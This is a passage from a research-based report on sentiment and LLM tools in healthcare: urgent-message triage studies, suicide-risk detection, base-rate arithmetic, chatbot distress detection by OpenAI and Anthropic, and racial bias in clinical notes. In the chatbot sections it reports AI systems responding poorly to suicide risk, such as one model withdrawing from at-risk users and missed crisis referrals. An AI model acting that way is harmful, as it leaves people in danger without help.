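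Patients who play down their symptoms are the most worrying group. In an opinion column, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that automated systems can spot someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". Sorting messages by tone would make this worse, because it would put strongly worded messages first.

Negative messages may also be too few to account for most of the urgent ones. Only about 3 percent of the San Diego patients' messages scored as negative, whereas most of the specialists in a study of an epilepsy clinic, described below, judged 12 percent of messages to be urgent. If both figures held in one inbox, a tool that flagged only negative messages would catch at most a quarter of the urgent ones. This is only a rough guide because the clinics differ. Neither study scored the same messages for both tone and urgency,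 so we can't tell from them how often the two diverge.

Tone may still influence an LLM that is asked about urgency. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis suggesting that ChatGPT could be more likely to give a psychosomatic explanation when told that the patient is anxious about her symptoms. The paper's own benchmark contains 3,600 sets of symptoms, each written in one plain version and two increasingly rambling ones. It tests diagnosis, but a similar design would work for urgency, since the label should stay the same when only the tone changes.

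### Measuring urgency directly

In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues tested six LLMs on 503 messages that adults with epilepsy or their caregivers had sent to one academic clinic between 2016 and early 2020. Five epilepsy specialists labelled each message urgent or not on medical grounds alone, after practising on 50 other messages until their kappa reached at least 0.80. The LLMs then classified the same messages. They received only the text of the message, with no examples, and a prompt to judge medical urgency and not interpersonal tone.

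Even after the training, all five specialists agreed on only 384 of the 503 messages. Sixty messages were called urgent by at least three of them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with the majority judgment as the reference standard.

| Model | Where it ran | Urgent messages caught (of 60) | Other messages flagged (of 443) | Flags that were urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 59 | 95 | 38% |
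| GPT-4o | Cloud | 53 | 59 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Hospital | 49 | 53 | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cloud | 47 | 50 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hospital | 45 | 82 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hospital | 34 | 23 | 60% |

GPT-5 missed one urgent message but flagged 154 as urgent, nearly a third of the inbox. Compared with GPT-4o, it caught six more urgent messages and raised 36 more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who has time to read the extra messages.

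Moura Junior and colleagues emphasise the more flattering finding that five of the six models missed no urgent message when all five specialists agreed. Only 13 urgent messages had unanimous agreement, and the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 75 percent. Each of the other 47 urgent messages was rated urgent by three or four specialists, and GPT-4o missed seven of them. A clinic cannot limit its inbox to messages on which five specialists would agree, so the table is the better guide. The preprint describes the models as comparable to the neurologists, but its accuracy tables include no neurologist's score.

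A larger test came from the same hospital system, Mass General Brigham, in December 2026. It compared six models on 1,303 portal messages, and GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones (Bruce, 2026, *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages*). One model matched the cloud tools while running on the hospital's own computers, which means patients' messages need not leave the hospital. Zero misses in 134 is much stronger evidence than the epilepsy study's zero in 13, though it is still compatible with a true miss rate of two or three percent. Missed messages also have to be weighed against false alarms. In the epilepsy study, GPT-5 caught all 13 of the undisputed urgent messages but also flagged 48 that all five specialists considered routine.

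### Ranking messages instead of labelling them

Specialists disagree about urgency partly because they have no shared definition. Gatto and colleagues know of no accepted standard for medical urgency outside emergency medicine. They therefore asked models an easier question, which of two messages is more urgent, and built the order of the inbox from the answers. The model compares each pair twice, with the messages in both orders, so that it gains nothing by favouring whichever comes first. The margin for message A over message B is

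η = P(A before B) − P(B before A)

where P is the model's probability for each answer. If η is positive, A wins and receives 1 + η points. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs, and the software sorts the messages by their total points.

The researchers tested this on posts from a medical forum, messages that experts wrote for the test, and 388 real messages from a large regional hospital in the United States. For the hospital messages, the models also received each patient's diagnoses, medicines, age and sex. The best model, a version of Google's MedGemma trained for the task, chose correctly in 77 percent of 566 pairs of real messages, compared with 68 percent before that training and the 50 percent expected from guessing. It was right for 92 percent of pairs at least four levels apart on the team's six-level scale, but for only 72 percent of those less than two levels apart. The hospital's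 secure computer could not run the largest models or connect to commercial ones, so stronger systems may do better.

The reference labels can be wrong for mild-sounding messages. An LLM inferred the urgency of each real message from the clinician's reply. A message was labeled level 1 if the reply sent the patient to an emergency department and level 5 if it suggested self-care. If a clinician read the "no rush" message about chest pressure too quickly and recommended rest, the message would get a low urgency label, and a model trained on it would learn the clinician's mistake.

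Ranking can also leave a routine message at the bottom of the inbox while newer ones keep moving ahead of it. Gatto and colleagues suggest including waiting time in the ranking, since some health systems require an answer within 72 hours.

### Triage in working clinics

Evidence from live use mostly concerns speed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Natural language processing NLP model sped up patient message management* summarises a study in which a clinician labelled 40,000 messages as urgent, clinician, refill, schedule or form. The team trained a model on these messages, used it at four outpatient sites, and compared the messages it routed with a sample of unrouted messages from the same sites and the same two weeks. The routed messages were handled faster. This is a benefit, but it does not show that the model caught the urgent messages, and the model would repeat any consistent errors in the single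 clinician's labels.

The developers of a tool at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group accepted lower scores on the usual accuracy measures to favour timely intervention, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. This makes sense if a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary check. The group also set up a central hub of clinicians to answer messages, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the software.

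### Angry messages and burnout

Baxter and colleagues scored messages in physicians' inboxes to study burnout, not for triage, and found no association between sentiment and burnout. Half of the physicians reported burnout. The messages they received had an average VADER score of 0.12, the same as those received by the other half, and about 5 percent of messages in each group were negative.

This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. After adjustment for the physicians' characteristics, the odds ratio linking the average score of patients' messages to burnout was 4.39, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 800, which is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. The analysis also averaged a year of messages for each doctor, and one threatening message would barely change that average even if the doctor remembered it for months.

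The scores were noisy as well. "Pain" and "cancer" were among the most common words in negative messages, so the negative class included messages about illness as well as hostile ones. Before scoring, the team also removed stop words, the common words that researchers often discard. Standard lists of these include "not" and "but", so if the team used such a list, VADER could not apply its rules on negation and contrast.

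The negative messages were more informative than the averages. Many contained expletives, and some of the frequent words expressed violence or hatred. Baxter and colleagues suggest that health systems could filter out expletives and threats, and identify patients who often send negative messages. Protecting staff from abuse is reasonable, but some of the published examples show the danger of hiding whole messages. One patient cursed a doctor for refusing to refill a prescription, and reported having come off bupropion, an antidepressant, as a result. A safer filter would mask the swear words or send the message to another member of staff, who would have to read it.

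### Scoring the replies

Researchers still use general sentiment tools on replies to patients. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, compared three sources of drafted replies to 51 messages from cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. One was the drafting tool built into Epic, a widely used electronic record system, and the other two were the clinic's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six clinicians rated the drafts without knowing where each came from. The team also ran VADER and TextBlob on the drafts and on the replies that clinicians had sent.

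| Source of draft | Overall quality (1–5, higher is better) | Editing needed (1–4, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 2.95 | 2.38 |
| Clinic's GPT-4.1 system | 4.27 | 1.46 |
| Clinic's Gemini 2.5 Pro system | 4.39 | 1.41 |

TextBlob scored Gemini's drafts as significantly more positive than GPT-4.1's, although the clinicians found no significant difference in quality between the two. Sentiment was a secondary, exploratory measure in this study, and the clinicians had rated empathy directly, so the scores added little. Another automatic measure, the estimated probability that a reply contradicted the patient's message, averaged 20 percent for the clinicians' own replies and 1 to 3 percent for the drafts. Cao and colleagues caution that these are a classifier's probabilities, not verified contradictions. A good reply sometimes has to contradict the patient, for example when the patient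 wrongly thinks it is safe to stop a medicine.

A sentiment score can show that one system's drafts use warmer words than another's, or that the wording changed after a software update, but not whether a reply is correct. "So glad you're feeling great, enjoy the extra energy!" is a very positive answer to the patient who stopped the blood thinner, and it could do serious harm. "Call an ambulance now, this could be a heart attack" contains nothing cheerful, but it is the right answer to some messages about chest pressure. Correctness is hard even for experts to judge. The six clinicians agreed much less about it (a weighted kappa of 0.25) than about empathy (0.61). The study did not establish that any of the drafts were safe, and it did not measure editing time or patient outcomes.

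Work on larger collections of drafts suggests that their main faults are in the content. Patient Care Online (2026) reported that a Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of where the editing time goes. Corrections to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, while changes to scheduling details took the most in total because they were so frequent. A wrong appointment date need not change a draft's tone, so a sentiment score would miss that error too.

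## Signs of depression and suicide risk in what people write

Inbox software is designed to identify what a patient needs from a clinic. Other software assesses a writer's state of mind from text, often when the writer has made no request. It may assign a label such as "depressed" or "high risk", which the writer may never see. This software commonly analyzes four kinds of text.

| Text | Who writes it | What the software usually learns from | What a flag can lead to |
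|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Anyone, for friends or strangers | Public statements of a diagnosis, forum membership, readers' ratings | Mostly nothing outside research, sometimes an offer of help |
| Crisis-line messages | Someone seeking help | Counsellors' reports on past conversations | An earlier place in the queue |
| Chatbot conversations | The chatbot's user | Company guidelines, clinicians' ratings | A helpline banner, human review, an alert to a relative |
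| Psychiatric notes | A clinician | Later hospital treatment or death | A call from the clinic, closer follow-up |

Classifiers for depression or suicide risk rarely use sentiment alone. They may also use the topics people write about, how often they write "I", or the time of night they post.

### Why anyone would look there

People sometimes write things they don't tell the people around them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old American woman who described her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought this was because of her job search. A therapist can respond only to what a patient reveals and may not see the patient for weeks, while some people write every day.

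Short scales, the usual alternative, are also weak, though clinicians have used them for about 50 years to sort patients into high and low risk of suicide. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, describe the scales' accuracy as generally poor, and many clinical guidelines strongly discourage using them.

Some evidence suggests that everyday writing contains signs of depression. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt and colleagues studied 683 emergency patients who had agreed to share their posts and medical records, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. A model that used only the words of posts written before the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.69, which rose to 0.72 when it used only posts from the last six months before the diagnosis. That is a modest result,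 but the model used existing posts and patients didn't have to fill in a questionnaire.

Although the scales are poor, software still has to beat them on the same task, and the comparisons below are discouraging.

### Sad words from healthy people, calm words from people in danger

Doctors diagnose major depression when someone has had low mood or lost interest in things for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, along with other symptoms such as poor sleep or trouble concentrating. A sentiment tool scores the words in one text. These invented posts show how much the score and the diagnosis can differ.

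| Post | Probable label | What it may be |
|---|---|---|
| "A year since Mum died. I miss her every single day." | Negative | Ordinary grief |
| "That exam killed me. I am deceased." | Negative | A joke |
| A bleak verse from a song, without quotation marks | Negative | A favourite lyric, or a hint |
| "Please share: if you feel hopeless, someone will listen." | Negative | An appeal for a helpline |
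| "Three years ago I was desperate and saw no way out. So glad I stayed." | Mixed or negative | Recovery |
| "Paperwork all done, and the dog has a lovely new home. At peace at last." | Positive | Possibly someone preparing to die |

The last post is the most worrying, because putting affairs in order, giving away things that matter and becoming suddenly calm after long distress are recognised warning signs of suicide. The writer could also be emigrating. "Positive" is the correct label for the words in either case, and only someone who knows the writer's circumstances can tell which explanation is right.

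Flat wording causes a similar problem. Depression can dull feelings and make people write less, so a very ill person may write short, neutral messages, or stop writing and get no score.

Better software can interpret some of the other posts correctly. An LLM would probably recognise the exam joke, especially if given the rest of the conversation, but many studies still rely on word lists. *In their own words* examined what adolescents typed on their smartphones in the ten days before a hospital admission related to suicide. The researchers counted suicide-related language with a list of keywords, slang and emoji. The list has high sensitivity, but it does not separate active intent from jokes or exaggeration. They used it because they knew of no newer model validated for the way young people write about suicide. Two clinicians also read the messages and marked events such as arguments, substance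 use and stress at school, which a count of alarming words would mostly miss.

### Who decided that the writer was depressed

Clinical interviews with thousands of people are expensive, so researchers often label a classifier's training examples in other ways. In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter* (2014), Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman searched for users who had publicly stated a diagnosis, in phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression", and compared their tweets with those of other users. Other teams treat posts in a support forum as examples of depression or suicide risk and posts from unrelated forums as the healthy comparison.

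Labels based on people announcing their own diagnosis are easy to collect and have some value, since someone who announces a diagnosis probably has one. But these people are not typical of people with depression. They may be well into treatment or active in campaigning, and they write about the illness more than people who hide it. The comparison group also contains people with depression who never mentioned it.

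When posts are labeled by forum, a classifier can also score well without learning anything about who is in danger. If it is trained to tell posts in a suicide support forum from posts in a cooking forum, it can rely on the subject or on each forum's habits of greeting and thanking. A support forum member who writes "I'm doing better, and I'm here if anyone wants to talk" is labeled a case, while a despairing post in the cooking forum is labeled healthy. Accuracy can still be excellent because the test posts have the same mistaken labels.

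In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala and colleagues trained classifiers for schizophrenia on several kinds of labels that stood in for a clinical diagnosis, including self-reported diagnoses. They then tested the classifiers on posts by patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. The classifiers did well on data like their training data and poorly on the patients' posts.

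Some newer methods rely less on writing from real patients. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), which covers LLMs in psychology, describes a project that used LLMs to generate artificial examples of suicidal writing for training. The developers included known risk factors to make the examples more realistic. This protects privacy and fills gaps in the data, but a detector could also learn an LLM's version of suicidal writing, which may differ from what suicidal people write.

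### Words in psychiatric records before a suicide attempt

Psychiatric notes have better labels, because hospital records show who was later treated for a suicide attempt. In an early example, Poulin, Shiner and colleagues built models from words and phrases in American veterans' records (*Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes*, 2014). They compared three matched groups of 70 veterans: those who had died by suicide, others who used mental health services, and others who did not.

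In a 2016 study of general hospital patients, McCoy and colleagues scored discharge notes with the Pattern lexicon, which they also used in their work on readmission. Patients with more positive notes had about a 30 percent lower risk of suicide. This association is ambiguous in the same way as the link between tone and death in intensive care.

Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues (2021), in *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records*, examined whether sentiment lexicons contain the words that matter for assessing suicide risk. They took 198,451 documents from a large mental health service in south London. Some were about 2,913 patients in the period before a hospital admission for a suicide attempt, and the rest were about 14,727 patients of similar age and the same sex who had no such admission. The team found 2,360 words that were significantly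 more common in the first set and 1,022 that were significantly more common in the second, and looked them up in six general lexicons.

| Lexicon | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SentiWordNet | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| EmoLex | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| AFINN | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Opinion | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| LIWC | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Pattern | 0.53 | 0.04 |

Recall here is the share of the first group's typical words that a lexicon contains, and precision is the share of a lexicon's matches that came from that group's list rather than the other. Both give more weight to the most characteristic words. Neither measures how many patients a tool would identify, since the study did not try to predict suicide attempts.

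Only a third of the first group's typical words had a sentiment value in any of the six lexicons. "Self", "staff", "said", "alcohol" and "a&e" (accident and emergency) were among the top ten and had none. Most people would not call these words negative, but they describe events and risk factors, so Bittar and colleagues suggest a list that marks words as risk factors or triggers instead of giving them sentiment values.

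Some of the values that did exist were strange. SentiWordNet treats "calm" as strongly negative and "anxious" as positive. It also counts "thoughts" as positive, although in these notes the word often appears in the phrase "suicidal thoughts". In one passage the paper lists "plan" as positive in EmoLex, but in another it lists the word among those with no value in any of the lexicons. Either way, "plan" would not count as a warning in a note about a patient who has made a plan to die.

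Four of the lexicons did give negative values to words typical of documents from before a suicide attempt, such as "harm" and "risk", and positive values to words typical of the comparison group, such as "pleasant". But patients who went on to attempt suicide had nearly three times as many documents each, and the comparison group's records may have included more letters, judging by words such as "appointment" and "please". Some of the vocabulary therefore reflects how much contact a patient had with the service.

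### What prediction models achieve

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, covering 35 million records and 249,000 events. Most used structured health records, though a few used text. AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.93. In the pooled analyses, sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 percent and specificity from 91 to 95 percent. The researchers conclude that the algorithms do no better than the old risk scales and classify as low risk more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide.

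Some studies look far better because of how researchers chose the participants. In a case-control study, researchers pick people who attempted suicide and a comparison group, so they decide the share of cases. Two of the reviewed studies show this effect.

| | Turkish study, 2023 | American study, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Case-control | Cohort |
| People | 218 | 864,222 |
| Share who had the outcome | 45% | 1.2% |
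| Positive likelihood ratio | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 83.5% | 6.0% |

The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is how many times more common a flag is among cases than among others. A flag was about equally informative in the two studies. It was right five times out of six in one and about once in 17 in the other, almost entirely because of the share of cases. The relation is

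odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Spittal and colleagues used this to estimate how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than their pooled results, would perform in real populations over a year. In the general population, where 0.01 percent of people die by suicide in a year, 0.1 percent of those flagged would do so. Among patients treated in hospital for self-harm, 2 percent die by suicide within a year, and 17 percent of those flagged would. In the same patients, 16 percent harm themselves again, and 66 percent of those flagged would. Even then, the flag is of little use for deciding who gets care, because patients without one are also at considerable risk. Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone treated for self-harm get a needs assessment, treatment for risk factors that can change, and proven aftercare.

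High accuracy can hide missed cases and false alarms. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, a national study, reports accuracy of 95 to 96 percent for three models. The models identified 30 to 34 percent of the adolescents who had attempted suicide (their sensitivity), and 23 to 27 percent of those they flagged had attempted suicide. These figures imply that about 2.7 percent of the adolescents had attempted suicide, so flagging nobody would have been more accurate.

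### 150 people in 100,000

Detecting what someone has already written is easier than predicting what they will do, so a text tool could have better error rates than these models. The base rate still limits it. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 people are at risk and that a tool has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It flags 135 of the 150 and misses 15. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,850, which is about 999 people. The positive predictive value is

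135 / (135 + 999) = 0.119

or about 12 percent. Seven of every eight flags are false alarms. The table shows how much depends on specificity.

| Specificity | At-risk people flagged | Other people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 135 | 100 | 57% |
| 99% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| 95% | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |

At 99 percent specificity, raising sensitivity to 100 percent would only add 15 true flags and increase the predictive value from 12 to 13 percent.

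The same tool's flags are right much more often where high risk is common. If 20 of every 100 people who contact a crisis line are at high risk, a tool with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity flags 18 of them and 4 others, so 82 percent of its flags are right. A company that quotes a predictive value from a crisis line has therefore shown very little about how often the same software's flags would be right on social media.

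Continuous monitoring increases the number of people wrongly flagged. A tool that scans everyone weekly at 99 percent specificity wrongly flags 1 percent of the people who are not at risk each week. If they are always the same people, the yearly total stays at 1 percent. If each week's errors are independent, about 41 percent of those not at risk will get at least one false flag within a year. The true figure lies between the two, and developers could measure it, but not with a single test on a fixed set of messages.

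### Tests of LLMs in 2025 and 2026

LLMs have improved detection. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* reports that they recognise suicidal thoughts and plans in text well, and do better still with a few examples or further training. But most studies report general classification scores instead of sensitivity and specificity at clinically sensible cut-offs, so readers can't do the calculation above with their results.

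Recent tests focus on how chatbots answer people in distress. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 LLMs, in 125 configurations, on the same 200 simulated conversations. These involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no danger at all. Another LLM, GPT-4o, graded the answers, and its grades matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2 percent of 6,751 items. The best models scored above 95 on the combined risk measure. Weaker models differed most in whether they asked about the risk, as a clinician would. Instructions to act like a therapist mainly helped the weaker models, and extra reasoning did not improve results on average.

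This is good evidence that leading LLMs can respond well when a conversation contains clear danger. It does not give a false alarm rate for ordinary use, because most of the 200 conversations were about danger, unlike the questions about recipes and homework that a billion people ask.

A model can also detect distress and handle it badly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025) tested an open model, OLMo-2-32b, in multi-turn conversations. The more signs of risk the user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking, contrary to clinical practice. Judd suggests this may leave people feeling dismissed or abandoned. The study covered only one model, so it is unclear whether others behave the same way.

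### What each error can do

A missed case can leave someone without help they have, in effect, asked for. It may also mislead others, such as a parent who has switched on alerts and takes the lack of them as a sign that all is well. In hospitals, high-risk patients typically get priority for aftercare, so the many people an algorithm wrongly rates as low risk may wait longer or get less.

False alarms can also cause harm. A high-risk label in a hospital can lead to psychiatric admission or close observation by nurses, according to Spittal and colleagues. Outside a hospital, a false alarm may bring police to someone's door or reveal to a parent something that a teenager had good reason to keep private. False alarm rates also differ by race and dialect.

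The most serious long-term risk is that some people will stop writing openly if they learn that software scans their writing for signs of illness, which would remove the main argument for scanning it. This is an inference rather than a documented harm, but two suicide prevention organisations have already lost trust in this way.

### Samaritans Radar, 2014

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Once a Twitter user signed up, the app scanned the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

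The app scanned people's tweets without their agreement and did not tell them who had signed up. Critics, many of whom had mental health problems, pointed out that a stalker or an abusive former partner could subscribe and get an email whenever the victim was at a low point. Defenders replied that the tweets were already public. They were, but an automatic alert about the writer's state of mind is very different from a public tweet that a few friends might notice, and data protection law treats such information as sensitive.

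Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It had not run long enough to show whether the alerts helped anyone. Its phrase list would have had the problems with jokes and lyrics described above, but the app ended because of objections about consent and who received the alerts. More accurate software would not have resolved those objections, since it would also have made the app more useful to a stalker.

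### Crisis Text Line and Loris, 2022

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteer counsellors answer people in distress by text message. It uses software to estimate risk from each person's first messages and moves the most urgent cases to the front of the queue. This is among the most defensible uses of the technology, because the writers have asked for help, danger is common among them, and a false alarm only makes other people wait slightly longer.

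In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had also shared data from these conversations with Loris, a for-profit company that the charity had founded and partly owned. Loris sold software that helped customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity said that it had removed identifying details and that users had agreed to its terms. Critics answered that people in a crisis can't be expected to study long terms of service, and that few would expect their messages to help a company sell software. Within days of the report, the charity stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete what it had.

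No leak of a texter's identity came to light, so the known damage was to trust. The data were valuable both to Loris and for triage because people in distress had written candidly.

### How chatbot companies detect distress

Chatbots now receive more disclosures than any helpline ever has. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which is 150 in 100,000, the same rate as in the worked example. It also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

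These figures come from a detector, so the base-rate problem applies to them too. OpenAI acknowledged that useful sensitivity means accepting some false positives and that the estimates could change materially, but it did not publish the detector's specificity. If the 0.15 percent were the raw share flagged by a tool with 99.9 percent specificity and 90 percent sensitivity, the true share would be only about 0.06 percent. The figure could also be too low, because it covers only explicit signs.

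OpenAI's 2026 announcements do not update the percentage. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the rate has stayed the same, it now represents about 1.5 million people a week. A detector with 99 percent specificity would wrongly flag another ten million. No company could have people read all of those conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

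OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content it should have blocked, and that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with risk that becomes visible only across several chats. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious concern arises. In tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 39 percent. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so it is unclear how many failures remain.

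OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name one person whom the company may alert. When automated monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, and they aim to decide in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason but no chat details. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that an alert may not reflect what the person is feeling. The design avoids the main faults of Samaritans Radar because the user chooses the contact, the contact has to accept, and a person checks each flag. The feature covers only people who set it up in advance, and it did not exist when the woman in NPR's report was confiding in ChatGPT.

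Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a milder response. When its classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, a banner offers helplines. Flagging novelists is acceptable when the result is a banner they can ignore. In the company's own late-2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86 percent of longer scenarios. Results on single messages are therefore a poor guide to conversations in which the danger emerges slowly.

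OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with alerts to parents in some high-risk situations. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the non-profit Common Sense Media, sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have.

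OpenAI disputed the test. It told Reuters that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The test accounts belonged to adults playing teenagers, so the result does not show how many real children the system misses. If alerts depend on weeks of history, as the testers suspect, the rule would sharply reduce false alarms but would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

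## Errors that fall more heavily on some patients

A tool's error rate can be much higher for some groups of patients than its overall average. If software classifies one group's ordinary messages as angry, or if staff write about that group more harshly, its members get worse scores than other patients in the same situation. The first problem requires changes to the software, such as no longer counting the word "blind" as negative. The second requires changes in how staff write, because better software can't remove harsh wording from a doctor's notes.

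### Bias in the text and bias in the tool

Stigmatizing language is wording in a record that casts doubt on, blames or belittles the patient. For example, a doctor who writes "claims the pain is 10 out of 10" instead of "reports pain of 10 out of 10" records the same fact but adds suspicion. If doctors use such language more often for one group, that group will get more negative scores even from a tool that labels every sentence correctly. The tool itself is biased if it mislabels one group's text more often when the writing by or about both groups is equally positive.

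The formula used above to compare hospitals shows how the two combine. Suppose a tool catches 80 percent of the negative sentences in every patient's notes. For Group A, 10 percent of sentences are truly negative and the specificity is 0.95. The table shows the results when Group B differs from Group A.

| How Group B differs from Group A | Truly negative | Specificity | Negative share the tool reports |
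|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 0.95 | 12.5% |
| Harsher text | 12% | 0.95 | 14.0% |
| Worse tool performance | 10% | 0.90 | 17.0% |
| Both | 12% | 0.90 | 18.4% |

The text alone adds 1.5 points to the gap, the tool alone adds 4.5, and together they add 5.9. Someone who saw only the reported rates of 12.5 and 18.4 percent might blame the doctors for the whole gap, although the software causes most of it. The biases can also cancel out. If the tool caught only two thirds of the harsher sentences about Group B, with its specificity unchanged, it would report 12.4 percent for that group, and the doctors' bias would not show in the results.

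### Notes about Black, Hispanic and White patients

Copied text can easily look like widespread prejudice, as a study of intensive care notes posted in 2022 found. The study used 99,936 notes on 3,748 patients aged 50 or over at a Boston hospital, all with septicaemia (a severe blood infection) or coronary artery disease, and compared Black and White patients of the same sex and diagnosis. The word "rude" appeared 36 times in 81 admissions of Black men with septicaemia and once in 712 admissions of White men with the same diagnosis, a 300-fold difference in rate. When the researchers read the notes, they found that all 36 came from one sentence that staff had copied from note to note, which also accounted for every "belligerent" in that group.

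The team also used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as anger and anxiety. Notes about Black patients had a significantly more negative overall tone among patients with septicaemia, but not among heart patients. Wherever anger or anxiety words differed significantly, they were more common in notes about White patients, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The most common words in LIWC's negative emotion category included "pain", "failure" and "shock", so much of the difference in tone could reflect illness. The average and median scores were similar for Black and White patients, and a small number of unusual notes produced most of the differences.

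The odds that a Black patient's notes mentioned an opioid painkiller were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69). This may mean that staff undertreated Black patients' pain, which other research has documented. It may also partly reflect opioid misuse, which was more common among White Americans at the time. Either way, a sentiment score would miss the difference, because leaving out a drug's name does not make a note sound harsher.

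Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, studied notes from outpatient visits, where patients can talk to their doctors more than in intensive care. They used SEANCE, a program that combines several word lists and accounts for negation, to score 12,905 notes by 281 physicians on 1,562 patients. Respect words, politics words, well-being words and note length did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. The other five measures did, and the table gives those differences after adjustment for age.

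| Measure | Baseline for White patients | Group that differed | Difference | Significant at the stricter 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative adjectives | 0.42 | Black | +0.07 | Yes |
| Fear and disgust words | 0.17 | Black | +0.007 | Yes |
| Joy words | 0.32 | Hispanic | −0.03 | Yes |
| Positive adjectives | −0.24 | Hispanic | −0.02 | No |
| Trust verbs | 0.16 | Hispanic | −0.009 | No |

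The gap between Black and White patients is about a sixth of the baseline for negative adjectives and about 4 percent for fear and disgust words. Physicians differed from one another far more, with a standard deviation for negative adjectives of about 0.35, five times that gap.

Bilotta and colleagues also asked 27 clinicians how strongly each kind of word would suggest bias if doctors used it more for Black or Latino patients. Negative adjectives scored 8.6 out of 10. But the question's examples were words such as "unkind" and "stupid", which few doctors would put in a diabetes note. SEANCE's fear and disgust list includes "abnormal" and "distress", which are routine in medicine. The survey therefore supports the idea that biased adjectives matter, but not that the program found any. The analysis also did not adjust for how severe each patient's diabetes was.

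### From negative sentences to a diagnosis of schizophrenia

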